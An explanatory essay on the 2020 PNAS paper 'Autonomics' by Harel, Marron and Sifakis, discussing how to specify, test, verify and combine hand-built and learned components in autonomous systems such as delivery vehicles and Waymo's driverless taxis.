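# "Autonomics" (2020): Harel, Marron and Sifakis on a foundation for engineering autonomous systems

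## The paper and the systems it is about

An autonomous system is a machine or program that pursues goals in a changing environment with little or no help from people. Examples include driverless cars, medical robots, farm machinery and the software that manages an electric grid. In July 2020, the computer scientists Harel, Marron and Sifakis argued in *Autonomics* that engineers lacked the means to build the more ambitious of these systems in a way that customers and regulators could trust. They called for a common engineering foundation, which they named "autonomics". The paper, which reports no experiments, defines terms, identifies three unsolved problems (specifying behaviour, analysing it, and combining hand-built models with machine learning) and calls on researchers and industry to work on them together.

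David Harel has been at the Weizmann Institute in Israel since 1980. According to the Royal Society's *Professor David Harel FRS*, he invented Statecharts, a graphical language for describing how a system moves from one state to another. Assaf Marron is in Harel's research group there, according to the science news site Hayadan. Joseph Sifakis works at Verimag, a laboratory of Université Grenoble Alpes in France.

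Harel, Marron and Sifakis published a first version of *Autonomics* as a preprint in November 2019. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the revised text online on 21 July 2020 and in its issue of 28 July. It was an Inaugural Article, part of a series by members elected to the US National Academy of Sciences in 2019. Harel's curriculum vitae at the Weizmann Institute of Science lists him as an International Member from that year. Sifakis and Harel returned to the subject in 2023 in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*.

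### The claim and the proposed foundation

Harel and colleagues begin with a modest example, a valet robot that parks cars. Customers and regulators could fairly ask whether the robot would notice a child left in a car or a dog under one, what it would do next, and how it would react to someone chasing it and yelling. They argue that more sensors and longer lists of test cases would not settle such questions, because engineers also have to vouch for the robot in dangerous situations that nobody has thought of yet. This leads to their main claim, that trustworthy next-generation systems raise fundamental issues that neither research nor industrial experience has dealt with adequately.

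In the preprint, Harel and colleagues say that many of the challenges would remain even if engineers solved every open problem in machine learning, or built their systems without it.

Harel, Marron and Sifakis imagine that autonomics would include recommended engineering practices and methods, pointers to tools, and open-source examples. It would also include what they call meta-information, chiefly reliable ways to choose among alternative designs. It would be public and keep evolving under the control of the community that uses it. They do not say who would convene that community, pay for the work or settle its disputes.

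Harel, Marron and Sifakis are more definite about where to start. They argue that the foundation should address the "burning" issues first and leave well-accepted principles of systems engineering alone, since an all-encompassing effort could obscure the innovations that justified it, or lead engineers to dismiss it as an attempt to "boil the ocean". In the preprint, they ruled out rewriting accepted principles. In the 2020 paper, they say only that the foundation should not attempt this "initially", and they ask engineers to evaluate any new approaches to ingrained practices that emerge.

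### Systems, agents and objects

The running example is a driverless vehicle that makes deliveries on a factory floor and in the yard outside. The paper uses *system* to mean whatever the development team sets out to build, in this case the whole vehicle. A system has two kinds of component, agents and objects. *Agents* are the parts the team designs. They pursue goals, which may change during operation, and they can monitor objects, change their state and coordinate with other agents. The factory vehicle might have one agent for everything or separate agents for scheduling, route planning, driving and gripping. *Objects* are components whose programmed behaviour the developers do not change, such as a bought-in motor, a set of cameras, or a steering mechanism that takes a wheel angle as input.

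Both kinds of component run on an *internal environment* made up of processors, batteries, an operating system and communication equipment. The *external environment* is everything the system might interact with, including machines on the factory floor, packages, other vehicles and, above all, people, who are unpredictable and often have the authority to change what the system does.

Much of this vocabulary comes from Sifakis's *Autonomous Systems* (2018), which described a system as agents and objects in a common environment whose collective behaviour has to meet global goals. But Sifakis defined objects as physical things that cannot compute. A camera with its own image-processing software would not fit that description, whereas under the 2020 definition it is an object as long as the vehicle's developers do not modify the software. The newer definition therefore depends on who builds a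 component rather than on what it can do. In a footnote, Harel and colleagues decline to decide whether a ready-made component that developers incorporate "as is" counts as an agent or an object, so the definitions do not settle how to classify a bought-in part that makes its own decisions.

### Five functions in one delivery

"Autonomics" defines a system as behaving autonomously if it carries out five functions with little or no intervention from humans or other systems. The paper's examples are scattered, but with a few added details they fit into a single trip in which the factory vehicle has to carry a fragile package across a busy yard to a worker and bring another back.

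*Perception* takes in signals from cameras, radar and other machines, interprets them and removes ambiguity, so that a tall shape ahead is identified as a person and not a post. *Model update* adds that information to a running model of the surroundings, including where the person is, how fast she is walking and which gates are open. *Goal management* then selects the goals that matter in this state, such as arriving on time, keeping the package intact and staying clear of the pedestrian. *Planning* computes a way to achieve them and turns it into commands for the motor and the steering.

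When goals conflict, goal management and planning can rank them, look for a solution that satisfies every constraint, keep several plans open and choose later, or consult a person or another system. If repair work blocks the usual route, the vehicle perceives the barrier, updates its model and plans again, without changing how it chooses goals or makes plans.

*Self-adaptation*, the fifth function, adjusts the goals and the decision process themselves through learning and reasoning. In the simplest case, the vehicle uses trial and error to get round a kind of obstacle that nobody specified. In a more advanced case, it re-examines its whole history of sensor readings, successes and failures to do better on later trips. In the most extreme case, a system revises its own purpose. Harel and colleagues imagine a driverless car that finds its user unable to travel and, unprompted, brings people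 or objects to the user or arranges a teleconference. They leave open when developers should curtail such freedom and have the system call on a human. The boundary between self-adaptation and ordinary replanning is also unclear, since getting round an obstacle by trial and error could count as either.

### From the thermostat to the driverless car

A thermostat also senses its surroundings and acts on them without help, and Sifakis used it in 2018 to show why that is not enough for autonomy. It switches the heating on at a minimum temperature and off at a maximum. It is automated but not autonomous, because its designer wrote that rule in advance for a fixed goal and a temperature reading needs no interpretation. In *Autonomous Systems*, a keynote talk given in Milan four months before the preprint, Sifakis (2019) placed the thermostat at the bottom of a scale of five machines.

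| Machine | What it senses | How it meets its goals |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Temperature | One goal; a controller fixed in advance |
| Automatic train shuttle | Changing configuration of the cars, state of equipment | Many fixed goals; a fixed controller with some adaptation during operation |
| Chess robot | Static positions on the board | Changing goals; planning during play from stored knowledge |
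| Soccer robot | Moving players and ball | Changing goals; planning during play from stored and newly generated knowledge |
| Driverless car | Moving vehicles and obstacles, state of road equipment | Changing goals; planning on the road from stored and newly generated knowledge |

In the 2018 paper, Sifakis makes the difference between a fixed controller and planning during operation precise by modeling an agent's environment as a graph, with states as nodes and actions as arrows. The agent controls some actions, such as braking, but not others, such as a worker stepping into the lane. Its goals are to avoid a bad state, such as a collision, and to reach a target state, such as a completed delivery. A plan is a part of the graph that excludes the bad state, that no uncontrollable action leads out of, and in which the agent can reach the target by choosing its own actions well.

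When the graph is finite, an algorithm can work out every such plan beforehand. When it is infinite or too complex, no one can write the controller in advance, and there is no theoretical guarantee that a plan exists. The machine has to look a limited number of steps ahead, using its own model of its surroundings, which may be out of date. A driverless car is always in this position, with a changing number of vehicles and obstacles around it.

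The two papers define autonomy differently. Sifakis wrote in 2018 that an autonomous agent uses at least one of the five functions, while the 2020 definition requires all of them. A chess robot meets the 2018 definition because it has to choose sub-goals and plan, but it would probably not meet the 2020 one because its board is fully visible and leaves nothing to interpret. Both papers treat autonomy as a matter of degree, with work divided between people and machine. The phrase "little or no intervention" allows for this but does not specify how much intervention is too much.

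The five functions changed little between 2018 and 2020. The second was "Reflection" in Sifakis's paper and in the preprint, and became "Model Update" in PNAS. In the Milan keynote, Sifakis had already spoken of an urgent need for "a common engineering foundation" and listed hybrid design, faithful simulation and validation as the essential issues.

### An older word

Biologists used the word *autonomic* before engineers borrowed it. Merriam-Webster dates the adjective's first known use to 1898, and *The Cajal School in the Peripheral Nervous System* credits the British physiologist John Langley with the concept of the autonomic nervous system, which governs the internal organs. The Collins dictionary defines *autonomics* as the study of self-regulating systems for process control.

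Readers are most likely to confuse autonomics with IBM's *autonomic computing*. Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, introduced that idea in March 2001 because computer installations had become too complex for their administrators. Ganek and Corbi explain the analogy in *The dawning of the autonomic computing era* (2003). The autonomic nervous system handles routine work so that the conscious brain doesn't have to, and autonomic computing would do the same for system administrators. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) describe systems that configure, optimise, repair and protect themselves. Each element has a manager that monitors, analyses, plans and executes. This loop clearly resembles the five functions in *Autonomics*.

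Harel and colleagues reply that such control loops are not sufficient for a system to move around and function correctly in open, real-world environments. They are right that the surroundings differ, because IBM's elements deal largely with signals and messages, while the factory vehicle deals with forklifts and pedestrians. But they make the two projects' architectures seem more different than they are.

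*Multi-agent systems*, another neighbouring field, studies how several agents with local goals can reach a common goal through rules of collaboration and distributed algorithms. This is only part of what autonomics would cover, since the factory vehicle could be autonomous with a single agent. The fields also overlap, as Kephart and Chess regarded autonomic systems as multi-agent systems.

In a footnote, Harel and colleagues acknowledge earlier uses of "autonomics" and define the word more broadly as the study and development of autonomous behaviour "both biological/natural and engineered". They hardly discuss biology in the rest of the paper, where they use the word to mean the foundation for engineering autonomous systems.

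### What sets the next generation apart

Harel, Marron and Sifakis use "next-generation" to mean systems beyond those in development in 2020. They expected such systems to become prevalent only after many years. They give three ways these systems differ from existing machines.

Next-generation systems will have many goals, which may conflict, whereas a chess program only has to win. The factory vehicle may be carrying a very urgent delivery through a chemical plant whose owner would like it to drive carefully through a stop sign, while its manufacturer has programmed it to obey the law absolutely, to limit liability. The 2020 paper added the stop sign; the preprint described only a critical delivery at risk because of a safety issue. The new version shows that the conflict is between two companies, each with a legitimate say over the same machine, so better engineering of the vehicle alone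 cannot resolve it. Harel and colleagues add that such decisions, however complex, do not require solving all the problems of general, human-level AI.

The systems' surroundings will also be far less predictable. The authors thought that existing technology could probably cope with varied road layouts, traffic volumes and speeds. They worried more about situations that human drivers handle routinely, such as cyclists weaving between road, pavement and crossing, a police officer's spoken or signalled instructions, a badly marked diversion, a rockfall that emergency crews have not yet reached, or a passenger who urgently wants to get out where there is no safe place to stop. As the machines become more numerous and more mobile, they will meet more combinations of such events.

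Finally, these systems will have to deal with people who are neither their users nor their operators. Conventional interface design assumes a trained person at a display and keyboard. A worker who drops a contact lens in the path of the factory vehicle may have no training and no controls, but she needs a way to stop it at once because it cannot see the lens. A colleague who has loaded the wrong package needs a way to call the vehicle back, and when repairs block its route, someone should be able to tell it in ordinary terms to use the ramp behind building C. Even in a routine handover of a fragile package, the vehicle must show that it is ready to let go and check that the recipient has a firm hold. Developers also have to ensure that its behaviour looks safe to bystanders as well as being safe.

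## Specifying and testing behaviour that cannot be foreseen

Before developers can show that the factory vehicle is safe, they have to state what it should do. Harel and colleagues make this the first of their three challenges. A specification guides the people who build and test a machine, and it gives machines and humans a common way to describe what is going on. Engineers already have many languages for writing specifications, built around procedures, logical rules, states or scenarios, but they have trouble deciding what to specify in the first place.

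### From one goal to several

Harel, Marron and Sifakis imagine an employer who wants to automate floor cleaning completely for the first time. The specification could list actions, such as where and how to sweep, or objects, such as the kinds of dirt to remove and where to remove it from. It could also describe the result, meaning how the floors and shelves should look at the end. Each choice leaves gaps. A robot that follows a list of sweeping movements may miss the dirt behind a chair that somebody moved that morning, while one that aims only for a clean floor might unplug a freezer to reach the dust behind it. The employer also has to explain when the robot may move small objects or disconnect devices and how much risk of breaking something is acceptable, which most human cleaners would not need to be told.

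As a remedy, Harel and colleagues propose *ontologies*, structured vocabularies of the objects, properties, actions and relations in a particular domain. These would draw on existing efforts such as Google's Knowledge Graph, but each entry might also describe what an object does, what a machine can do with it and how other systems will probably react. The vocabulary would not have to be complete. If the factory vehicle met something it could not recognise, it could send a picture to a server, which would either identify the object or tell the vehicle what to do. In the preprint, Harel and colleagues also wanted developers in new fields to fill gaps in the vocabulary and share their additions. This would spread knowledge quickly once somebody had it. However, the server cannot identify an object that is new to everyone, and it may not reply in time.

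Combining goals is harder still. Harel and colleagues doubt that anyone can prescribe in advance what a system should do in every case that involves major human and business risks. They think this is often almost impossible even for a single situation described in ordinary language. A surgical robot has to decide exactly where to make the first incision, and a car may have a split second to choose between two very bad options. Even after the event, with the facts in front of them, courts debate at length whether a person in such a position acted reasonably.

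"Autonomics" suggests putting weights, priorities and mutual constraints on goals, and letting the components responsible for different goals negotiate while the system runs. Concise explanations of the system's decisions would then help developers adjust the rules. These tools make the ranking of goals explicit, but somebody still has to choose it. In the example of the urgent delivery and the stop sign at the chemical plant, no delivery is urgent enough to justify ignoring the sign if obeying the law has absolute priority, whereas a sufficiently urgent one will outweigh the sign if both goals carry weights. The choice between priorities and weights therefore largely settles the dispute between owner and manufacturer, even before anyone sets specific weights.

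### Behaviour that nobody specified

Developers discover some requirements only when a machine is running. Harel and colleagues describe a factory vehicle or golf cart that repeats its path so precisely that it wears a track in the floor or the grass. It breaks no rule and would pass every test, because nobody thought to require variation in its path. Once the developers have seen the track, they might randomise the route, publish a list of suitable surfaces or use the predictability elsewhere in the system.

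The computer scientist Donald Knuth warned users of a program that he had only proved it correct, not tried it. Harel and colleagues take his remark to mean both that proof has limits and that a system's makers learn what they want from it by watching it run.

Since most simulations will run with nobody watching, Harel, Marron and Sifakis would like software to detect such *emergent behaviour*. The preprint describes monitors that would turn event records or video into short symbolic descriptions of anything the specification does not require, forbid or allow. But that includes almost everything a vehicle does, even the order in which its wheels cross a crack in the floor, so a monitor needs a criterion for which patterns matter. They seem to have wavered over how serious this problem is. In the preprint, they wrote that capturing unexpected behaviour formally "would appear to be impossible"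 without an adequate specification of the unexpected. The 2020 paper calls it "a major challenge".

Even a routine account of what a machine did can be hard to produce. In *Creating a Foundation for Next-Generation Autonomous Systems*, an abridgement of the 2020 paper written with Sifakis, Harel and Marron (2021) point out that event logs and videos may be too long or too arcane for a court or an engineering review with a customer. A human summary is shorter but prone to error and bias.

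### What a test has to establish

The second challenge in the 2020 paper is analysis, which it uses to mean simulation, testing, formal verification and validation against customers' actual needs. None of these gives complete assurance, so engineers have to combine them.

Simulation needs a model of the surroundings. Harel and colleagues want separate libraries for different domains, since a hospital has little in common with a road. They also want languages that let engineers choose how much detail to simulate. In the preprint, they add that engineers should be able to state clearly what a model leaves out. Many things are worth including. A small vehicle moving through a crowd has to avoid collisions, but it might also splash someone as it crosses a puddle, startle people by appearing silently beside them or get tangled in a cable.

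Test tools also have to report what the machine perceived. Suppose engineers set up two posts slightly further apart than the width of the factory vehicle, to find out whether it will drive between them or go round. If it drives between them, it may have mistaken one of the posts for something else and never judged the gap, in which case the result doesn't show what it will do at the next narrow gap. Harel and colleagues therefore call for "state-aware" test equipment, which records the state of the surroundings and of the vehicle, together with what the vehicle perceived. Engineers can compare these records to tell whether they tested what they meant to test.

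They also need to know how many of the relevant situations their tests have reached. This *behavioural coverage* includes the combined states of the system and its surroundings, and the paths that lead to those states. Software testers often measure the share of a program's statements that their tests have run, but a vehicle could run every statement in its program without meeting a cyclist and a reversing forklift at the same time.

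As an invented example, suppose that thirty yes/no features describe a scene, such as whether it is raining, whether a person is in the lane and whether the package is fragile. These features can combine into 2³⁰ situations, or about 1.07 billion. Testing them all at one per second would take about 34 years.

Harel and colleagues hope to shorten such work with *metamorphic testing*, in which engineers check one scenario thoroughly and then quickly extend the result to others that differ only in small physical ways. If ten of the thirty features make no difference, about 1.05 million (2²⁰) situations remain, and testing them takes about 12 days.

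This shortcut is valid only if the ten features are irrelevant. In their 2023 paper, Sifakis and Harel require related scenarios to satisfy the same set of properties, so that a monitor checking those properties gives the same result for each. The colour of a worker's jacket can matter even if no braking rule mentions it, because a camera could miss a grey jacket against wet concrete. Engineers therefore have to rule out effects on both perception and planning, including effects that appear only when several features coincide. Sometimes they can do this by showing that a component never receives the feature as an input. Otherwise they have to compare samples of supposedly equivalent scenes, which can refute the equivalence but cannot prove it.

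The example also leaves out the order in which situations occur. What the vehicle has just seen may affect what it does next, so engineers might want to test every ordered pair of situations. The twenty remaining features give 2⁴⁰ pairs, which would take about 35,000 years to test instead of 12 days. Metamorphic testing can greatly reduce the work, but engineers may still have to decide which sequences matter most.

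### What a proof can add

Formal verification is attractive because a mathematical proof can cover every situation. Harel and colleagues thought in 2020 that even the best methods worked only for single components or greatly simplified models of a whole system. Three years later, Sifakis and Harel concluded that formal verification of an autonomous system's global properties "is not feasible" because vehicles join, leave, move and regroup. For many questions about systems with an arbitrary number of components, no algorithm can always find the answer, even when each component has only finitely many states.

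Harel, Marron and Sifakis illustrate a related problem with four vehicles that arrive together at a four-way stop. Each obeys the right-of-way rule by waiting for another, so none moves. A correct proof that every vehicle obeys the rule would therefore not guarantee that traffic keeps moving.

"Not feasible" is nevertheless stronger than this argument supports. The lack of a general algorithm does not rule out a proof about one particular system. Cost is also a weaker objection than it was in 2020, because AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs about ordinary software, which used to demand a great deal of specialist labour. (Neural networks raise further difficulties.)

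Making proofs easier to produce does not make specification easier. A proof shows that a program meets the statements somebody wrote down. If the statement is that the vehicle stops for every person it detects, the proof holds even when the vehicle hits someone it failed to detect. A proof that the golf cart always keeps to its route would not have prevented the damage to the grass. Harel and colleagues expected these statements to be as hard to write as the specification itself, partly because good behaviour is often a matter of degree.

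### How much miles prove

Makers of driverless vehicles often cite the distance their vehicles have covered. Harel and colleagues considered this an inadequate measure of behavioural coverage for machines that will operate in large numbers worldwide. Their preprint summarises the reasoning they rejected as "I've driven a hundred million miles without an accident, so it's safe." In the 2021 abridgement, Harel and Marron write more mildly that such measures "will have to be extended". In 2023, Sifakis and Harel extended the criticism to simulated miles, which they said are not all equally effective.

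Driverless vehicles would have to travel about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that they have fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. This figure assumes that human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a round number close to the US average. If fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). To rule out a rate of r or more with 95% confidence, that probability must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least −ln(0.05)/r, or about 3/r. If the driverless vehicles have one fatal crash, the requirement rises to about 474 million miles. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, made this kind of calculation well known in 2016.

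A hundred million accident-free miles would thus be compatible with a fatal crash rate up to three times the human rate, but they would be strong evidence about ordinary accidents, which are far more common. The preprint's example does not separate the weak inference about fatal crashes from the strong one about ordinary accidents.

Real records are now long enough to test the point. The most extensive evidence concerns Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and, unlike its competitors, publishes its driverless mileage. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, compared Waymo's vehicles with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. It reported in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the vehicles had 68% fewer crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles, against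 about 222 billion human miles in the same places and period. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher. The study counted only the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that the researchers judged a person would typically report to the police, so its results depend partly on that judgement.

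Waymo's own figures are more recent and more favourable. They cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and show 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95% less frequent, with about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. The benchmark comes from police-reported crashes in the same areas, excludes freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, it also allows for those that human drivers never report. Waymo's researchers published the approach in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which examined eleven types of crash over 56.7 million miles. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because its mileage is too small for a statistically significant result, which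 is consistent with the calculation above.

The two analyses use different methods but reach similar conclusions. The mileage data are good evidence that these vehicles have crashed less often than human drivers in these cities, and the preprint understated what such statistics can establish.

The objection in "Autonomics" about coverage holds up better. Waymo argues that difficult situations come up regularly at its scale, so a vehicle that could not handle many of them would not have such a low crash rate. This is convincing for uncommon hazards but not for extremely rare ones. A situation that arises once in a billion miles has only about a 24% chance of having occurred even once in 271 million, yet a much larger fleet would meet it repeatedly. Waymo's cities also get hardly any snow. Its totals combine many versions of the software, whereas the calculation assumes a constant rate, and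 Harel and colleagues were worried about updates released without adequate testing. Waymo itself evaluates each new version against a set of acceptance criteria before release and treats the crash record as a later check.

### Do driverless taxis refute the thesis?

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, the year the paper appeared, and has since expanded without the shared foundation that Harel and colleagues considered essential. In the preprint, they had acknowledged that insurance to compensate for errors, combined with a justice system that holds companies to account, "may indeed enable deployments" with existing practices and no technological breakthrough. They also mentioned the alternative of limiting the machines' autonomy and keeping humans ultimately responsible.

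The 2020 paper omits this concession and sets insurance and the courts aside as beyond its scope. That is a pity, because the concession makes clear that Harel, Marron and Sifakis were arguing about trustworthiness, not about whether companies would find a way to deploy the vehicles. The crash records are harder to reconcile with their argument, since they are evidence that the vehicles are safer than human drivers.

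One could reply that the thesis concerns the next generation of machines, not today's. Sifakis and Harel gave a technical reason for that distinction in 2023. They argue that restricting vehicles to a defined area greatly simplifies perception, because the surroundings are more predictable and far fewer interactions are possible. Operators can also install extra equipment there. The engineering body SAE International classes such vehicles as Level 4, and Sifakis and Harel see a significant gap between them and Level 5 vehicles, which could drive anywhere. Waymo's vehicles are Level 4 and can ask a remote human for help in unusual situations. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) notes that no Level 5 vehicle exists yet.

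By the paper's criteria, driverless taxis are an intermediate case. They deal daily with cyclists and pedestrians who are neither users nor operators, as next-generation systems will have to. But their task is not much broader than "reaching a destination without collisions", which the paper gives as an example of a narrow, well-defined goal for a vehicle. Their surroundings are unpredictable, but within limits the operator has chosen.

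The reply is fair to the text, but it makes the thesis hard to test. If every machine that succeeds without the foundation is counted as part of the present generation, no success can count against the claim. Harel, Marron and Sifakis could avoid this by fixing the conditions in advance, for example a service that drives in any city and any weather without prior mapping, and by stating what safety record would change their minds. Even then, a successful company might have privately built its own scenario generators, simulators and measures of coverage. Its success would count against the need for a shared, public foundation, but it wouldn't show whether anyone could have succeeded without those techniques.

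## Combining hand-built models with machine learning

Engineers can write down a vehicle's behaviour themselves or let a computer infer it from examples. Harel and colleagues make combining these two methods their third challenge. They call software *model-based* if people have described the problem and the required behaviour in the problem's own terms, such as speeds, lanes and packages. *Data-driven* software derives its behaviour from observation. The main example is machine learning, particularly neural networks. A training procedure adjusts a network's many numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples.

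### A rule that is easy to write

Harel, Marron and Sifakis list six differences between the two methods, and the clearest is about requirements. In their example, a vehicle must brake when it senses a stationary obstacle and the stopping time at its current speed is less than one second. A programmer can write this rule as a line of code that compares two numbers. A network that has learned from good and bad examples to avoid collisions contains no such line. Engineers can add examples of correct braking, but the network may fit them all and still use a threshold of 0.8 seconds, or brake only for obstacles that resemble those in its training examples.

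The rule also seems to be wrong, at least if "stopping time" means the time a vehicle takes to come to a halt. A vehicle that slows by 5 metres per second every second needs 0.8 seconds to stop from 4 metres per second, but 2 seconds from 10. The rule would therefore make it brake when it is slow and not when it is fast. Harel and colleagues probably meant the time left before the vehicle reaches the obstacle. The mistake strengthens their argument, because anyone can find it by reading the rule, and a programmer can correct it by replacing one quantity. With a network trained on examples labelled by the same rule, engineers would have to notice the error in its driving, relabel the examples and retrain it.

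The life cycles of the two kinds of software also differ. Conventional projects go from requirements to design, code and tests, whereas machine learning projects go through collecting and checking data, training, evaluating and retraining. Conventional engineers are supposed to write readable code and divide it into parts whose roles they understand. This division helps them find faults and predict what a change will affect. Developers of learned systems tend to train one network for the whole problem, and how it works is often a mystery. Even if tools could extract the rules behind a large network's behaviour, Harel and colleagues expect that those rules would match its actual mechanism much less closely than a programmer's comments match source code.

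A neural network is hard to test or verify when nobody can state precisely what it should do. Certification is also difficult. Standards such as DO-178B for aircraft software and ISO 26262 for car electronics call for guarantees that model-based methods can in principle provide at design time, but developers have no equivalent way to provide them for learned components.

Harel and colleagues say they set aside the open research problems within each method to concentrate on integration. But two of those problems are explaining and verifying neural networks, and progress on them would shorten the list. The differences in life cycle and requirements would probably last longer.

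### Five ways to combine the methods

The preprint described the difficulty of combining the methods but proposed no designs. In the 2020 paper, Harel and colleagues added five.

In a *pipeline*, one method preprocesses data for the other. A network in the factory vehicle could turn camera images into a list of objects with their positions and speeds, and hand-written code could plan a path around them. Engineers can inspect the list and prove properties of the planner, but those proofs don't guarantee that the vehicle will avoid a worker the network has missed.

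*Divide and conquer* splits the problem into parts and assigns each to the method that suits it. For example, a learned component might read traffic signs while a rule keeps the vehicle below the known speed limit. This confines machine learning to the tasks that need it, but mistakes can arise at the borders between tasks.

A *protective wrapper*, usually made of rules, restricts a learned component to a permitted range of decisions. For example, a network could choose the factory vehicle's path, while a rule overrides any choice that would bring the vehicle within a metre of a person. Engineers then have to verify only the rule, which is far simpler than the network. The 2023 paper develops a similar idea as runtime assurance. But the wrapper still depends on perception to locate people, and it needs a safe alternative to the path it rejects, which can't be stopping if a lorry is reversing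 towards the vehicle.

Engineers can also keep a design mostly model-based and use *learned black boxes* for particular jobs, such as enriching sensor data. The overall structure stays readable, and engineers can replace one box without rebuilding the rest. But people still have to foresee the situations this structure must handle.

Finally, engineers can build two complete solutions, one with each method, and combine their outputs by *voting*. If each solution fails in one situation in a thousand and the failures are independent, both will fail together in one situation in a million. But if both rely on the same camera, and low sun blinds it in one situation in 10,000, they will fail together at least a hundred times as often. The two solutions can also disagree, so the designers need a third solution or a rule for breaking ties.

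### Who decides which road it is

Harel and colleagues suggest that model-based software might keep a vehicle in its lane on a clean, well-marked highway, while a learned component could handle a road covered with sand. On the clean road, the software can measure the distance to the lane markings and steer accordingly. Sand hides the markings, and it is hard to write rules for locating the lane from tyre tracks, the verge and the movements of other vehicles together.

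Something then has to decide which component is in charge as the vehicle moves. Harel and colleagues point out that this is itself a design problem, which engineers could solve with either method or a mixture. They could write a rule that hands over control when less than 70% of the markings are visible. But sand often lies in patches, so control might pass back and forth every few seconds, and measuring the visible share would probably require a learned component anyway. A network trained on pictures of clean and sandy roads might cope better with patches, but it could classify a snow-covered road as either clean or sandy. A mixed design might let the network judge the surface and use a rule to slow the vehicle whenever the network is unsure.

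Choosing the wrong component can matter more than the quality of either one. Suppose the vehicle mistakes 1% of sandy stretches for clean ones, and the clean-road software loses the lane on half of these. The vehicle would then lose its lane on one sandy stretch in 200, even if the learned component never failed. Engineers who tested each component only on its own kind of road would not discover this.

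### How Waymo divides the work

Waymo's vehicles now combine several of these designs. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that developers used to rely on many specialised modules, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for traffic lights, which became unmaintainable at scale. Waymo has moved to fewer, larger learned models and added a separate validation layer. This layer checks every path the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

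This layer is a protective wrapper, but not the simple set of rules that Harel and colleagues had in mind. Waymo describes it as "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Waymo does not specify which checks are fixed rules, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the layer anyone could formally verify.

Another concern is that programs built on the same model may have the same weaknesses. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a single underlying model powers the driving system, the simulator that tests it and the "Critic" that evaluates it, even though Waymo wants the Critic to keep the driving system from "grading its own homework".

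In 2023, Sifakis and Harel named Waymo as a developer of end-to-end solutions "based solely on ML" (machine learning). *End-to-end learning* means training one system to go from sensor input to action, without hand-designed stages in between. But Waymo says it rejects pure end-to-end driving as a "black box". If Waymo's account is accurate, the company they cited as an example of the wrong approach is good evidence for hybrid design.

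### How large a network engineers can verify

In 2020, Harel and colleagues called the first results on verifying neural networks "very promising". One of their examples was *Reluplex* (2017), in which Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues verified networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. Each unit in these networks passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For any one combination of units passing numbers on and units giving zero, the whole calculation is linear and easy to analyse. But a network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so a verifier must avoid checking them one by one.

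*Reluplex* was tested on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each of its 45 networks has 300 units and about 13,000 parameters. Some of the original verification runs took days, and others never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools have now settled all 186 questions about these networks, within a limit of about two minutes per question. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. One of these tools, which came second overall, was written in two months with the AI system Claude Code. The winning tool also proved all 18 properties set for an image-recognition network with 138 million parameters, roughly 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

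The networks are now far larger, but the properties are of different kinds. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can specify what it should advise over a range of situations. They could specify the braking rule in the same way if a network received speed and distance as numbers. An image network receives pixels, and nobody knows how to define "a stationary obstacle" as a range of pixel values. Verifiers usually start from a particular image and check whether small changes to it could alter the network's output. In a test meant for indoor robots, the best tools proved 93 of 100 such properties, but these covered camera movements of only around a hundredth of a millimetre.

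Tools sometimes cannot prove even these limited properties. The competition included three networks for recognising traffic signs, the task that Harel and colleagues considered an easy choice for machine learning. Each had fewer than two million parameters. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, and the winning tool refuted 36 by finding slightly altered images that the networks misclassified.

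Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that classified 84% of its test images correctly, with proof for 66% that tiny changes to the image would not affect the answer. For a similar network trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57% and 35%. Transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, are even harder to verify. The designers of the competition's two transformers for classifying images deliberately kept them small, with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

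Sifakis and Harel's 2023 statement that "one cannot verify" learned components is therefore too broad, although in practice it still holds for a complete vision system. As a compromise, they suggest "relative verification", in which engineers prove the conventional parts correct, assuming that the learned parts are correct. They add that a learned part's correctness would presumably be probabilistic, so the proof would not rule out failures of the whole system.

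### How much general intelligence is needed

Harel and colleagues also see next-generation systems as part of a transition from narrow to general AI, which they say neither conventional techniques nor machine learning can achieve alone. It is not clear how much general intelligence they think these systems need.

In the preprint, Harel and colleagues wrote that strong AI, meaning general intelligence, was "not a prerequisite". In a footnote to the 2020 paper, they make the slightly weaker claim that it isn't necessary to solve *all* the problems of human-level AI. In the closing discussion, they conclude that replacing people in understanding situations and making decisions requires "some aspects of general AI".

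These statements are compatible, since a machine may need some elements of general intelligence but not others. They also fit the preprint's claim that many challenges would remain even if machine learning's open problems were solved, because a better network would not settle the dispute over the stop sign.

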